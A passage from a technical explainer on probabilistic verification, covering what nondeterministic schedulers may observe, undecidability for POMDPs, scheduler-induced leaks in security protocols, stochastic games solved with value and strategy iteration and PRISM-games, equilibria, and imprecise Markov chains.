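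Sarkis and Zanasi represent programs as diagrams. Ordinary inputs enter a box from the left and results leave on the right, while unknown bits enter on separate wires from below. An unknown that the program uses twice is a wire that splits in two. Every knight command introduces a new unknown, and an if adds up the unknowns in its two branches. Hoisting fails because a step with one unknown adds two unknowns when it appears in both branches but only one when it comes before the if. The derivation that merged the two courier programs therefore stops at step 2 instead of step 1.

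In exchange, Sarkis and Zanasi get a complete set of equations for their diagrams: two diagrams describe the same function from settings to probabilities exactly when the equations can turn one into the other. They started from an existing set for circuits with random bits and had to add only a source of unknown bits and rules for how its wires behave. Under one of these rules, producing an unknown bit and throwing it away is the same as not producing it. Liell-Cock and Staton's original semantics has no complete set of equations yet, because nobody has found one for random processes whose number of outcomes need not be a power of two.

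## What may a scheduler know when it chooses?

In Imp, the scheduler makes every nondeterministic choice before any coin is flipped, while in noDice each choice can depend on the results of all earlier flips. Most real decision-makers have some information but not all of it. For example, a driver can see the road but not the control tower's radar. A scheduler class is the set of all schedulers that use only certain information, and the worst case depends on which class the verifier searches.

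Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, use a game in which one man tosses a fair coin and another guesses how it landed. The two men act in parallel:

```
process 1:   coin  = flip(1/2)
process 2:   guess = choose(heads, tails)
```

Nothing in this text says whether the second man can see the coin. The probability that the guess is right depends on it:

| What the guesser sees first | Lowest | Highest |
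|---|---|---|
| the coin | 0 | 1 |
| a blurred view that is right 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A standard model checker (a program that computes such bounds automatically) gives the first row, because it allows a scheduler that lets the first man toss and then picks the matching guess for the second. Giro and D'Argenio point out that the checker still gives 1 if the first man hides the coin until the other has guessed, although the true value is then 1/2.

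### Classes of scheduler

Schedulers differ in whether they use chance, what they remember and what they see:

| Class | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| deterministic | always picks one definite option |
| randomised | may toss its own coins to pick an option |
| memoryless | uses only what it sees now |
| history-dependent | uses everything it has seen so far |
| full observation | sees the state itself |
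| partial observation | sees signals, and several states may give the same signal |
| oblivious | sees nothing, so it follows a plan fixed in advance |
| distributed | each component chooses from what that component has seen |

Under partial observation, a scheduler must make the same choice after any two histories that look the same to it at every step, or use the same probabilities if it is randomised.

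A deterministic scheduler is a randomised one that gives a single option probability 1, and a memoryless scheduler is a history-dependent one whose choices don't depend on the past. A scheduler doesn't have to use everything it observes, so with unlimited memory, every oblivious scheduler is also a partial-observation scheduler, and every partial-observation scheduler is also a full-observation one. An oblivious scheduler need not be memoryless, because a plan such as "slow, then fast" requires counting steps.

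In a distributed scheduler, each component has its own scheduler, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the probabilities these schedulers assign to its parts. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) notes that with only one component, this is an ordinary scheduler. If one component makes all the choices and sees nothing of the others, the scheduler is oblivious.

Under the product rule, two components that each pick 0 or 1 without communicating cannot both pick 0 half the time and both pick 1 the other half. That distribution is a mixture of two allowed ones, so the distributions that distributed schedulers produce need not form a convex set. But adding mixtures to the set never changes the bounds.

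### When the current state is enough

In a finite MDP with full observation, memoryless deterministic schedulers attain both the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a target. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2026) give this as a standard result in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*. A verifier can therefore ignore all other schedulers when computing these two probabilities.

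To see why, let v(s) be the largest probability of reaching the target from state s. What happens after s depends only on s and on later choices, so a plan that works well after one route to s works equally well after any other. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For every s outside the target,

v(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · v(s′).

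Memory does not help the scheduler, and neither does randomness, because tossing a coin between actions gives an average of their values, which is never more than the best of them.

To maximize the probability of reaching the target, a scheduler must pick, among the actions that attain the maximum in the formula, one that also makes progress. Suppose that in state s the action "go" leads straight to the target and the action "wait" leads back to s. Then v(s) = 1 and both actions attain the maximum, but a scheduler that always waits never reaches the target. The minimum doesn't have this problem, because a scheduler trying to avoid the target can wait forever. Both values can be computed by linear programming in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the model's size.

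This result applies when the target may be reached at any time. With a deadline, the best choice can also depend on the time left. The drawing of the runway had a separate circle for each position at each time, so each state included the time. A driver who sees the vehicle's position but has no clock or memory must use the same speed every time the vehicle is short of the runway, which lowers the highest collision probability from 0.625 to 0.5625.

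In an infinite MDP where a state has infinitely many actions, like the earlier choice among unlimited exit probabilities, schedulers may get arbitrarily close to the minimum without attaining it. Bertrand and colleagues explain that if every state of an infinite MDP has finitely many actions, some memoryless deterministic scheduler attains the minimum, but there may be no scheduler that attains the maximum.

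### Seeing less requires remembering more

Take a lock with two keys, A and B, and no display. It opens if someone presses A and then B, and any wrong key jams it for good. The lock looks the same before each press. An attacker who knows the code has these chances:

| Attacker | Highest probability of opening the lock |
|---|---|
| memoryless, deterministic | 0 |
| memoryless, randomised | 1/4 |
| remembers how many keys they have pressed | 1 |

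The first attacker presses the same key every time, so it never gets in. The second presses A with probability p each time and succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Randomness can therefore partly replace memory, but a verifier that searched only memoryless schedulers would put the risk at no more than 1/4, even though an attacker who remembers whether it has already pressed a key always gets in.

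A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the scheduler receives signals instead of seeing the state. The scheduler can summarise its whole history as a belief, which is the probability of each state given the actions and signals so far. We can then treat the beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed MDP, but this MDP is usually infinite. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, a system has moved into one of two hidden states, and each further uneventful signal makes the second state less likely. After n such signals its probability is 1/2^n, so it never reaches 0 and each signal produces a new belief.

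### No algorithm for the maximum

Restricting the scheduler to realistic information makes the maximum probability of reaching a target impossible to compute in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can compute this probability for every POMDP, or even approximate it to within a useful margin, as *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Even if a model is guaranteed either to have a plan that succeeds with probability above 99% or to have no plan that succeeds with probability above 1%, no algorithm can always tell which is the case.

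This is so even when the scheduler sees nothing and a plan is just a string of actions. Such a model is called a probabilistic finite automaton. One way to see the difficulty is through a puzzle with tiles, known as the Post correspondence problem. Each tile has a word on top and another below, and there are unlimited copies of every tile:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
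| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. Here the order 1, 3, 2, 3 works, since both rows read 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, even if the sets are limited to five tiles.

Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, turns each tile into an action. He recodes the words with the digit pairs 11 and 12 and reads them as decimal fractions, so 1112 becomes 0.1112. Playing an action changes the probabilities of the states in a way that appends the tile's digits to two fractions, 0.v for the top row and 0.w for the bottom. After some rescaling, the plan ends in a chosen state with probability above 1/7 exactly when

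10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)²

is positive, where |v| is the number of digits in v. If the rows match, the second term is 0 and the result is positive. If they differ, the second term is always the larger. So anyone who could decide whether some plan gets above 1/7 could solve every such puzzle. The automaton has only seven states, but it can store strings of any length in the digits of its probabilities. Rote proves that the question is undecidable even for one fixed automaton in which only the starting probabilities vary. His proof covers comparison with an exact threshold, whereas the result of 2003 also rules out approximation.

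Giro and D'Argenio extend that stronger result to distributed schedulers. They build a system with two components. One runs the automaton and has no choices to make, and the other picks the next action without seeing the automaton's state. A deterministic distributed scheduler for this system is a string of actions.

They also have to show that randomised schedulers do no better. After any one local history, a randomised choice has a success probability that is an average of those of its options, so some single option does at least as well. Replacing the random choices one history at a time gives a deterministic scheduler that is at least as good up to any given number of steps. Giro and D'Argenio (2009), in *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems*, prove that randomisation does not raise the highest probability of any event, not just of reaching a target.

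### What an algorithm can still compute

With a deadline, there are only finitely many deterministic plans, so a computer can try them all, although their number grows exponentially. A computer can also decide whether some scheduler reaches the target with probability exactly 1, because the answer depends on which states are possible and not on how probable they are. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), this decision takes exponential time, while whether schedulers can get arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable.

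For schedulers that see nothing, the minimum probability of reaching a target is easier to approximate than the maximum. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) gives an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on this minimum. Each lower bound is the smallest probability of reaching the target within r steps, found by trying every plan of length r. The upper bounds come from plans that eventually repeat a block of actions forever. The two sequences of bounds converge to the same value, so the algorithm stops when they are close enough.

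Bertrand and colleagues extend this to every POMDP. A scheduler trying to avoid a target forever either reaches it or eventually becomes almost certain of avoiding it forever. Whether the scheduler can be sure of avoiding the target depends only on the set of possible states, and a finite system has finitely many such sets. The calculation can therefore stop at any belief that puts probability at least 1 − ε on a set of states from which avoidance is certain, which changes the answer by at most ε. A scheduler trying to reach a target has no comparable stopping point, because searching further may always find a better plan. Comparing the minimum probability of reaching the target with an exact threshold is still undecidable.

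This difference matters for safety. Giro's example is a system that should send a message with probability at least 0.8, whatever resources are available. The worst case is the minimum probability of sending the message, which an algorithm can approximate if the environment has no access to the system's internal state. If the requirement is instead that harm should be unlikely, the worst case is the maximum probability of harm, which no general algorithm can approximate under the same condition.

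Recent work looks for kinds of POMDP in which the maximum is manageable too. In a revealing POMDP, every visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state to the scheduler, so uncertainty disappears from time to time. Asadi and colleagues approximate the maximum for these POMDPs in exponential time. Fijalkow and colleagues approximate it, without giving a time bound, for POMDPs in which the scheduler always knows the state once it has learned it. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) surveys several more restricted kinds, including one in which the scheduler sees either the exact state or nothing at each step.

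### Schedulers that leak secrets

In security, a scheduler that sees everything can make a sound protocol appear insecure. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) gives an example with two senders and a receiver. The receiver tosses a coin to decide whose message to accept, then broadcasts "ok". The signal is the same in both cases, so nobody outside should learn whose message was accepted. But if two attackers are waiting for the signal, a scheduler that has seen the coin can deliver it to the first attacker if the receiver chose the first sender, and to the second attacker otherwise. Whichever attacker receives "ok" then knows which sender was chosen.

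The same thing happens in the dining cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers have finished dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to know whether it was one of them without learning which. Each tosses a coin that only they and the neighbour on their right can see. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see "agree" or "disagree", except that a cryptographer who has paid says the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so the number of "disagrees" is even if the employer paid and odd if one of the cryptographers did.

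The order of the cryptographers' announcements may reveal who paid, even though the announcements themselves do not. A scheduler that knows who paid can make that person speak first. This leak can occur even when every cryptographer follows the protocol, and it exists only because the model lets the order depend on a secret.

Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi use labels to remove the leak. A scheduler in their language can select the next step only by its label. If both outcomes of a coin toss lead to steps with the same labels, the scheduler's choice cannot depend on the outcome. All other choices stay visible to the scheduler, so the modeller can hide individual coin tosses. Equal labels work much like equal names in Imp.

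They also prove that a process can toss a hidden coin at any point before it uses the result, and no outside observer can tell the difference. This is false with an ordinary scheduler, as it is in noDice, because the scheduler can react to a coin that has already landed. The proof excludes processes that copy themselves without limit, because tossing once before copying is different from tossing in every copy.

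Canetti and colleagues had split the scheduler in two a year earlier. They group each component's actions into tasks, and one scheduler fixes the order of the tasks in advance. The second scheduler, the usual cryptographic adversary, makes the remaining choices within each task using only what the components communicate.

### Agreement by tossing coins

What the scheduler knows also affects how long a protocol takes. In randomised consensus, processes that run at unpredictable speeds toss coins until they agree on a value. Suppose that in each round, n processes toss fair coins and send their results to a coordinator. The coordinator can't wait for all the results, because some processes may have crashed, so it compares the first two it receives and stops if they match.

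If the order of arrival is independent of the coins, the first two match half the time, and the protocol takes two rounds on average. A scheduler that sees the coins can deliver one head and one tail first unless all n coins agree. They all agree with probability 1/2^(n−1), so with ten processes this strategy raises the average to 512 rounds.

Well-designed protocols do much better, but the gap remains. A strong adversary is a scheduler that sees every coin flip and all of memory. Attiya and Censor proved in 2008 that when n processes communicate through shared memory, even the best protocol needs an expected total number of steps proportional to n² against a strong adversary. Against an oblivious adversary, Aspnes gave a protocol in 2012 whose expected number of steps per process grows only as log log n.

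### Which class to assume

As with the sensor and the driver earlier, overestimating what the scheduler knows can only loosen the bound, but underestimating it can make the bound false. For example, if the cryptographer who paid takes slightly longer to answer, the order of the announcements depends on the secret, and a proof that assumes the order is independent of the secret doesn't apply to the real dinner.

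It therefore makes sense to start by assuming full observation, which is the safest assumption and needs the least computation. If the resulting probability of harm is below the limit, the modeller doesn't have to establish what the scheduler can see. If it isn't, the modeller has to justify each restriction on what the scheduler knows. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti, 2014) describes a method for distributed systems that uses an ordinary model checker and refines the model step by step to tighten its bounds. Like any algorithm for this problem, it cannot find the exact maximum in every case.

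One can also keep the all-seeing scheduler and prove only what holds for every choice it makes. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if two processes share no variables and each tosses a fair coin, the results are independent however the scheduler orders the steps. This remains true if the processes read a shared variable whose value is fixed. If they write to a shared variable, independence may fail, as in the earlier program where the scheduler could make y equal to x. One can still prove in their logic that x is a fair coin and that y is 0 or 1, but not how often y is 1.

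## How is a controller verified against an opponent with its own aims?

So far a single scheduler has made all the open choices, and a verifier has looked for the best or worst scheduler. This approach doesn't work when an engineer is still designing the controller and the environment is also unpredictable, because the engineer chooses only the controller's actions and must allow for anything the environment might do.

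Suppose an automated vehicle can wait or cross, and another driver sees what it does before going slow or fast. The probability of a collision is:

| | Driver goes slow | Driver goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle waits | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle crosses | 0.6 | 0 |

The useful answer here is 0.2, which is the worst case if the vehicle waits. The vehicle should wait, because the worst case after crossing is higher. If we instead model this as an MDP and treat every choice as demonic, the answer is 0.6, because we assume that the engineer designs the vehicle as badly as possible. If we treat every choice as angelic, the answer is 0, because we assume that the driver helps.

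### Two players and chance

In a two-player stochastic game, the actions of a controller and an opponent determine the probabilities of the next state. The game is turn-based if only one of them has a choice in each state, and concurrent if both choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice. A strategy is a scheduler for one player's choices, so the controller's strategy is its policy. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines an MDP as a stochastic game with one player, and a Markov chain as one with no players.

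Lloyd Shapley introduced the concurrent version in *Stochastic Games* (1953). His players receive payments in every round, and every round has some chance of being the last. Anne Condon's *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (1992) studied turn-based games, called simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, describes the use of such models in synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller. The players are the system and its environment, and the remaining moves are random.

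The value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the target that the controller can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. It is also the lowest probability to which the opponent can limit the controller. In a finite turn-based game, both players have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness. Knowing the controller's optimal strategy in advance therefore does not help the opponent.

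### Value iteration

Take a robot that has to deliver a parcel. At a crossing, it can dash or take a detour. A dash succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a crash. The detour succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads into an alley, where the opponent moves. The opponent can push the robot, which makes it crash with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the crossing. Or the opponent can block the alley, in which case the robot gets through and delivers the parcel with probability 0.4 and otherwise crashes. The values satisfy

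v(crossing) = max(0.6, 0.5 + 0.5 · v(alley)),

v(alley) = min(0.5 · v(crossing), 0.4).

Value iteration starts with a guess for each state and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides. Here are the results from two starting guesses, 0 and 1:

| Passes | Crossing, from 0 | Crossing, from 1 | Alley, from 0 | Alley, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
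| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.6625 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.3375 |
| 6 | 0.6625 | 0.66875 | 0.33125 | 0.3375 |

The columns that start from 0 give the value of a game that stops after the given number of moves, with an undelivered parcel counting as a failure. The robot does best to dash with one or two moves left, and to take the detour with three or more. The exact values are 2/3 at the crossing and 1/3 in the alley.

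Many tools iterate only from 0 and stop when no value changes by more than some small amount, such as a millionth. This test gives no bound on the error. For example, in some state the robot might deliver the parcel with probability one in a million at each step, crash with the same probability, and otherwise stay put. The state's value is 1/2, because delivery and a crash are equally likely in the end. The first pass raises the estimate from 0 to 0.000001, and the tool stops there. Iterating from 1 as well would have exposed the problem, because the upper estimate would still be near 1. The two estimates come within 0.01 of each other after about 2.3 million passes.

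The upper estimate can also get stuck. In a modified game, the detour always leads to the alley, where the opponent either sends the robot back to the crossing unharmed or lets it through to a road on which it succeeds with probability 0.8. The true value is 0.6, because the robot can do no better than dash if the opponent always sends it back. But the estimates from above settle at 0.8 for both the crossing and the alley. The crossing's estimate stays at 0.8 because the robot can take the detour to the alley, and the alley's stays there because sending the robot back seems no better for the opponent than letting it through.

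Kelmendi, Krämer, Křetínský and Weininger published a fix in 2018. Their algorithm looks for sets of states in which play could continue forever, and lowers the upper estimate there to the value of the best exit the controller can take by itself, which here is the dash, at 0.6. The two estimates then always converge, so the algorithm can stop with a guaranteed bound on the error.

An alternative, strategy iteration, fixes a strategy for the controller, computes the opponent's best reply, and then changes the controller's action wherever another would do better. In the original delivery game, suppose the robot starts by dashing. The opponent's best reply is to push, which makes the alley worth 0.3 and the detour 0.65. The robot switches to the detour, the values become 2/3 and 1/3, and no further change helps. A third method writes the whole game as an optimisation problem with quadratic terms.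 In *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022) implemented all three methods in one tool and found improvements to each that could speed it up considerably.

### How hard are these games?

If the controller has n states with two actions each, it has 2^n deterministic memoryless strategies, so trying them all is impractical when n is large. A single strategy can be checked in polynomial time, because fixing it leaves the opponent with an ordinary MDP, which linear programming can solve. A good strategy for the controller is therefore a short proof that the game's value is at least, say, 1/2, and a good strategy for the opponent is a short proof that it is less. This puts the problem in both NP and coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs a computer can check quickly. Problems in both classes often turn out to have polynomial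 algorithms, but for over thirty years nobody found one for these games.

Strategy iteration usually needs few rounds, so it looked like a candidate for a polynomial-time algorithm until 2009, when Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which a standard version needs exponentially many. The best general bounds were subexponential. In 1995 Walter Ludwig gave a randomised algorithm for games with two actions per state, with an expected running time that grows roughly as 2^√n for n states. Halman, in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, obtained a subexponential bound for games with any number of actions per state.

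The position changed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) judged that, if the proofs hold up, they amount to more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades. His catalogue of the results, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games and the related mean-payoff and parity games. In a mean-payoff game, the players compete over the average payment per step. In a parity game, the winner depends on which states recur forever. A quasipolynomial running time grows like n raised to a power of log n, which for large n is far less than 2^√n but more than any polynomial. A quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games had been known since 2017.

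The new bound matters more for theory than for verifiers. In the simplest formulas, n^(log₂ n) drops below 2^√n only when n passes 65,536, where both equal 2^256, more steps than any computer could carry out. Tools will probably keep using value and strategy iteration, which typically run much faster than their worst case.

A polynomial algorithm for all simple stochastic games would be a further step. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) shows that one would follow from a polynomial method for deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution. Semidefinite programs extend linear programs with constraints on whole matrices, and the exact complexity of solving them has also long been an open question. Two other papers, both from 2026, deal with games without chance. *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*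 proves a polynomial bound for one class of these games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* gives algorithms that are fast on average after small random changes to the input.

Algorithms for the one-player case, where the controller is fixed and only the opponent chooses, have also improved. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026. The number of arithmetic steps needed to find the opponent's best reply therefore no longer depends on how many digits the probabilities have. The result does not cover finding the best controller.

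### Choosing at the same moment

Suppose two vehicles meet head-on, and each swerves left or right. Call the two sides of the road by the same names for both, so that they collide if their choices match:

| | Opponent left | Opponent right |
|---|---|---|
| Controller left | collision | safe |
| Controller right | safe | collision |

If the controller swerves left with probability p, the probability of a collision is p against an opponent who goes left and 1 − p against one who goes right. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2. Without randomness, the controller can't guarantee any chance of avoiding a collision, because an opponent who knows its rule can always match it. An opponent who sees the controller's choice before moving can also match it every time, as in the earlier coin-guessing game, so the engineer can claim 1/2 only if the opponent can't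 react in time.

Equal probabilities are best only because the table is symmetric. If a match on the right causes a collision only half the time, the controller should choose p so that p = (1 − p)/2. It then goes left with probability 1/3, and the probability of a collision is 1/3.

In a game with many rounds, each entry of the table is the expected value of the next state, and value iteration solves one table per state on every pass. Solving each table requires a small linear program, so concurrent games take much more computation than turn-based games of the same size.

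Concurrent games may also have no optimal strategy. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman gave an example in 1998. A person is hiding and wants to run home, and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round, the person hides or runs while the opponent throws or waits:

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person hides | gets home safely later | another round |
| Person runs | is hit | gets home |

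If the person runs with probability 0.01 in every round, a throw hits with probability 0.01, and if the opponent never throws, the person eventually gets home. So the person succeeds with probability at least 0.99. Running with probability 0.001 raises this bound to 0.999, and smaller probabilities bring it arbitrarily close to 1, so the value of the game is 1. No strategy achieves this value, because a person who never runs never gets home if the opponent keeps waiting, and one who might run in some round can be hit in that round. Similarly, when the opponent had an unlimited choice of exit probabilities, it could approach a value but not reach it.

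This problem arises because the number of rounds has no limit. If the game has a deadline, or a fixed chance of ending after every round as in Shapley's games, both players have optimal strategies, although these may have to be randomized.

### PRISM-games

PRISM-games automates these calculations. Taolue Chen, Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and colleagues developed it from the probabilistic model checker PRISM. The user describes the states and moves in a small modelling language and specifies which player controls each choice. The tool returns the value and a strategy that achieves it, or one that comes close if no strategy achieves it exactly. Version 3.0, released in 2020, added concurrent games.

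The property language is called rPATL, for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. A query names a coalition of players in double angle brackets, and all the other players work against it. For the delivery game,

```
<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F "delivered" ]
```

asks for the highest probability of eventually ("F") delivering the parcel that the robot can guarantee, and the answer is 2/3. Replacing Pmax=? with P>=0.65 gives a yes-or-no question: does the robot have a strategy that delivers with probability at least 0.65 against every strategy of the opponent? It does. Similar queries with R in place of P concern expected costs or rewards, such as the energy used before delivery.

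Changing the coalition changes who is on whose side:

| Coalition | Query | Answer at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| robot and opponent | lowest probability of delivery | 0.6 |
| robot | highest probability it can guarantee | 2/3 |
| robot and opponent | highest probability of delivery | 0.7 |

The first and last rows put both players under one scheduler and so are the two answers that an MDP would give.

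Reachability queries can also be used to check parity conditions, which can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) gives a direct translation, after which an engineer can use an ordinary solver for simple stochastic games.

### Households that share a power supply

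*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2013) uses PRISM-games to check a published scheme for managing energy in a microgrid, a small local electricity network. A task, such as running a washing machine, costs more when more tasks are running. To spread out demand, a household with a task to run first checks the current cost. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts the task. If not, it starts the task only with an agreed probability and otherwise tries again later. The scheme's designers had simulated it assuming that every household follows this rule.

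Chen and colleagues modelled two to seven households over three days, with each household as a player. The largest model had more than six million states. They let some households ignore the rule and choose their own starting times, while the rest followed it. Households that ignored the rule got more value for their money than those that followed it, so selfish users had a reason to abandon the scheme.

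Two households and two hours are enough to see why. Each household has one task, which is worth 1 if it runs alone and 1/2 if both tasks run in the same hour. Waiting until the second hour reduces the value by a fifth. The rule is to toss a fair coin and start now on heads:

| Behaviour | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| both follow the rule | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| first always starts now, second follows the rule | 0.75 | 0.65 |
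| both always start now | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first household gains 0.075 by cheating, partly at its neighbour's expense, and if both cheat, both are worse off than under the rule. A simulation in which everyone tosses the coin shows only the first row. An MDP that maximises the total would not reveal the problem either, because a single scheduler would choose for both households, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

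Chen and colleagues proposed letting the network's manager cancel tasks when the cost exceeds the limit, and found that this removed the incentive to cheat. In the small example, a cheat who loses the task whenever both run at once gets 0.5, less than the 0.675 from following the rule.

### Is a zero-sum opponent too hostile?

The games solved so far are zero-sum, meaning that whatever helps the controller hurts the opponent by the same amount. Few real parties have aims so directly opposed to the controller's. For example, a household wants cheap electricity and a driver wants to get home, and neither gains from the controller's failure.

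The zero-sum guarantee still holds against them, but the controller may do worse than it could. Suppose an automated vehicle and a driver arrive at a junction, and each either goes or waits. The payoffs, with the vehicle's first, are:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| Vehicle waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Against a driver who cares only about hurting it, the vehicle can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 3/14, or about 0.21, by going with probability 1/14. But a crash would also hurt the driver in this example, so the two could do much better.

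The usual model for players with their own aims is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The junction has three such equilibria. In two of them, one party always goes and the other always waits, with payoffs of 3 and 1 respectively. In the third, each goes with probability 3/14, and they crash about 4.6% of the time. A traffic light that picks one party at random to go gives each an average payoff of 2 with no crashes, and neither gains by disobeying it. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players act on a shared signal. PRISM-games can search for both kinds of equilibrium in concurrent games, and users can ask for one with the highest total payoff.

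Using equilibria also has drawbacks. The modeller has to know what the other party wants, whereas a zero-sum analysis needs only a list of what it can do. A game may also have several equilibria and no reason to prefer one. The two equilibria in which one party always goes both have a total of 4, and if the vehicle's designers expect one while the driver expects the other, the two may crash every time. Computation is also harder. Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved in 2011 that no algorithm can always decide whether a turn-based stochastic game with enough players has an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1.

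An equilibrium is a prediction of what the other party will do, and a limit on the probability of harm should hold even if that prediction is wrong. An engineer can still use equilibria to find controllers that other people have reason to cooperate with, and then check each controller against every strategy the other party could use. At the junction, this check distinguishes the two equilibria with equal totals. A vehicle that always goes earns 3 if the driver waits but crashes if the driver goes, while one that always waits never crashes and earns 1 if the driver goes and 0 if the driver waits.

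## How does a system evolve when its transition probabilities are known only within bounds?

Even a system with no controller can have transition probabilities that nobody knows exactly. An engineer who has watched a pump for a year may be confident only that its probability of failing in any given week is between 0.01 and 0.03. An imprecise Markov chain has a credal set of next-state distributions for each state, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary Markov chain. In an interval Markov chain, the most common kind, the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies given lower and upper bounds on each transition probability.

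To define what the model means, we have to specify the bounds on the unknown probabilities, whether those probabilities stay the same over time, and what they may depend on.

### One chain, three answers

A system with two states, a and b, starts in a and at each step switches to the other state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. It is in a after two steps if it switches twice or not at all, and we want to find the lowest probability of this.

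- If one unknown probability p governs every switch, the system is in a with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.
- If the probability may change from p at the first step to q at the second, the expression becomes pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is smallest when one of them is 0.2 and the other 0.8, which gives 0.32.
- If the probability may also depend on the current state, the worst case is to switch with probability 0.8 in a and 0.2 in b. Wherever the system is after one step, it is then in a after the next with probability 0.2.

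The answers move further apart as time passes:

| Lowest probability of being in a after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one probability for every switch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.392 | 0.5 |
| may change between steps | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
| may also depend on the current state | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first two rows, the upper probability also approaches 1/2, so in the long run we know almost exactly how likely the system is to be in state a. In the last row, the range is still 0.2 to 0.8 after a million steps.

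### The lower transition operator

The last row is the easiest to compute. Let f give a payoff f(y) to each state y. The lower transition operator T turns f into a new function Tf, whose value in state x is the lowest expected payoff one step later:

(Tf)(x) = the smallest value, over distributions q in the credal set of x, of the sum over y of q(y) · f(y).

In the example, f is 1 in a and 0 in b. From a, the expected payoff is lowest if the system switches with probability 0.8, so (Tf)(a) = 0.2. From b, it is lowest if the system switches with probability 0.2, so (Tf)(b) = 0.2 as well. Since Tf is 0.2 in both states, applying T again leaves it unchanged, and the lower bound for two steps is also 0.2.

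With interval bounds, each minimum takes little arithmetic. Suppose the next state has value 0, 4 or 10, with probabilities in [0.3, 0.6], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.5]. We first give each state its lower bound, for a total of 0.6. We then assign the remaining 0.4, starting with the state of lowest value. The state with value 0 gets 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound, and the state with value 4 gets the other 0.1. The lower expectation is 0.6 · 0 + 0.2 · 4 + 0.2 · 10 = 2.8.

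Three properties define lower transition operators in general:

- Tf is never less than the smallest value of f.
- T(f + g) is at least Tf + Tg.
- T(λf) = λTf for every number λ ≥ 0.

It follows that adding a constant to f adds the same constant to Tf, and that raising f never lowers Tf. The upper transition operator, which gives the highest expected payoff, maps f to −T(−f). Any operator with these properties comes from exactly one choice of credal sets, as with the previsions that describe programs, so we can specify a chain by giving either the operator or the credal sets.

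*Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) proved that applying the operator n times gives the exact lower expectation of f after n steps, even if the distribution at each step may depend on the whole history. The argument works backwards, as it did for the runway, because the worst choice at each step depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

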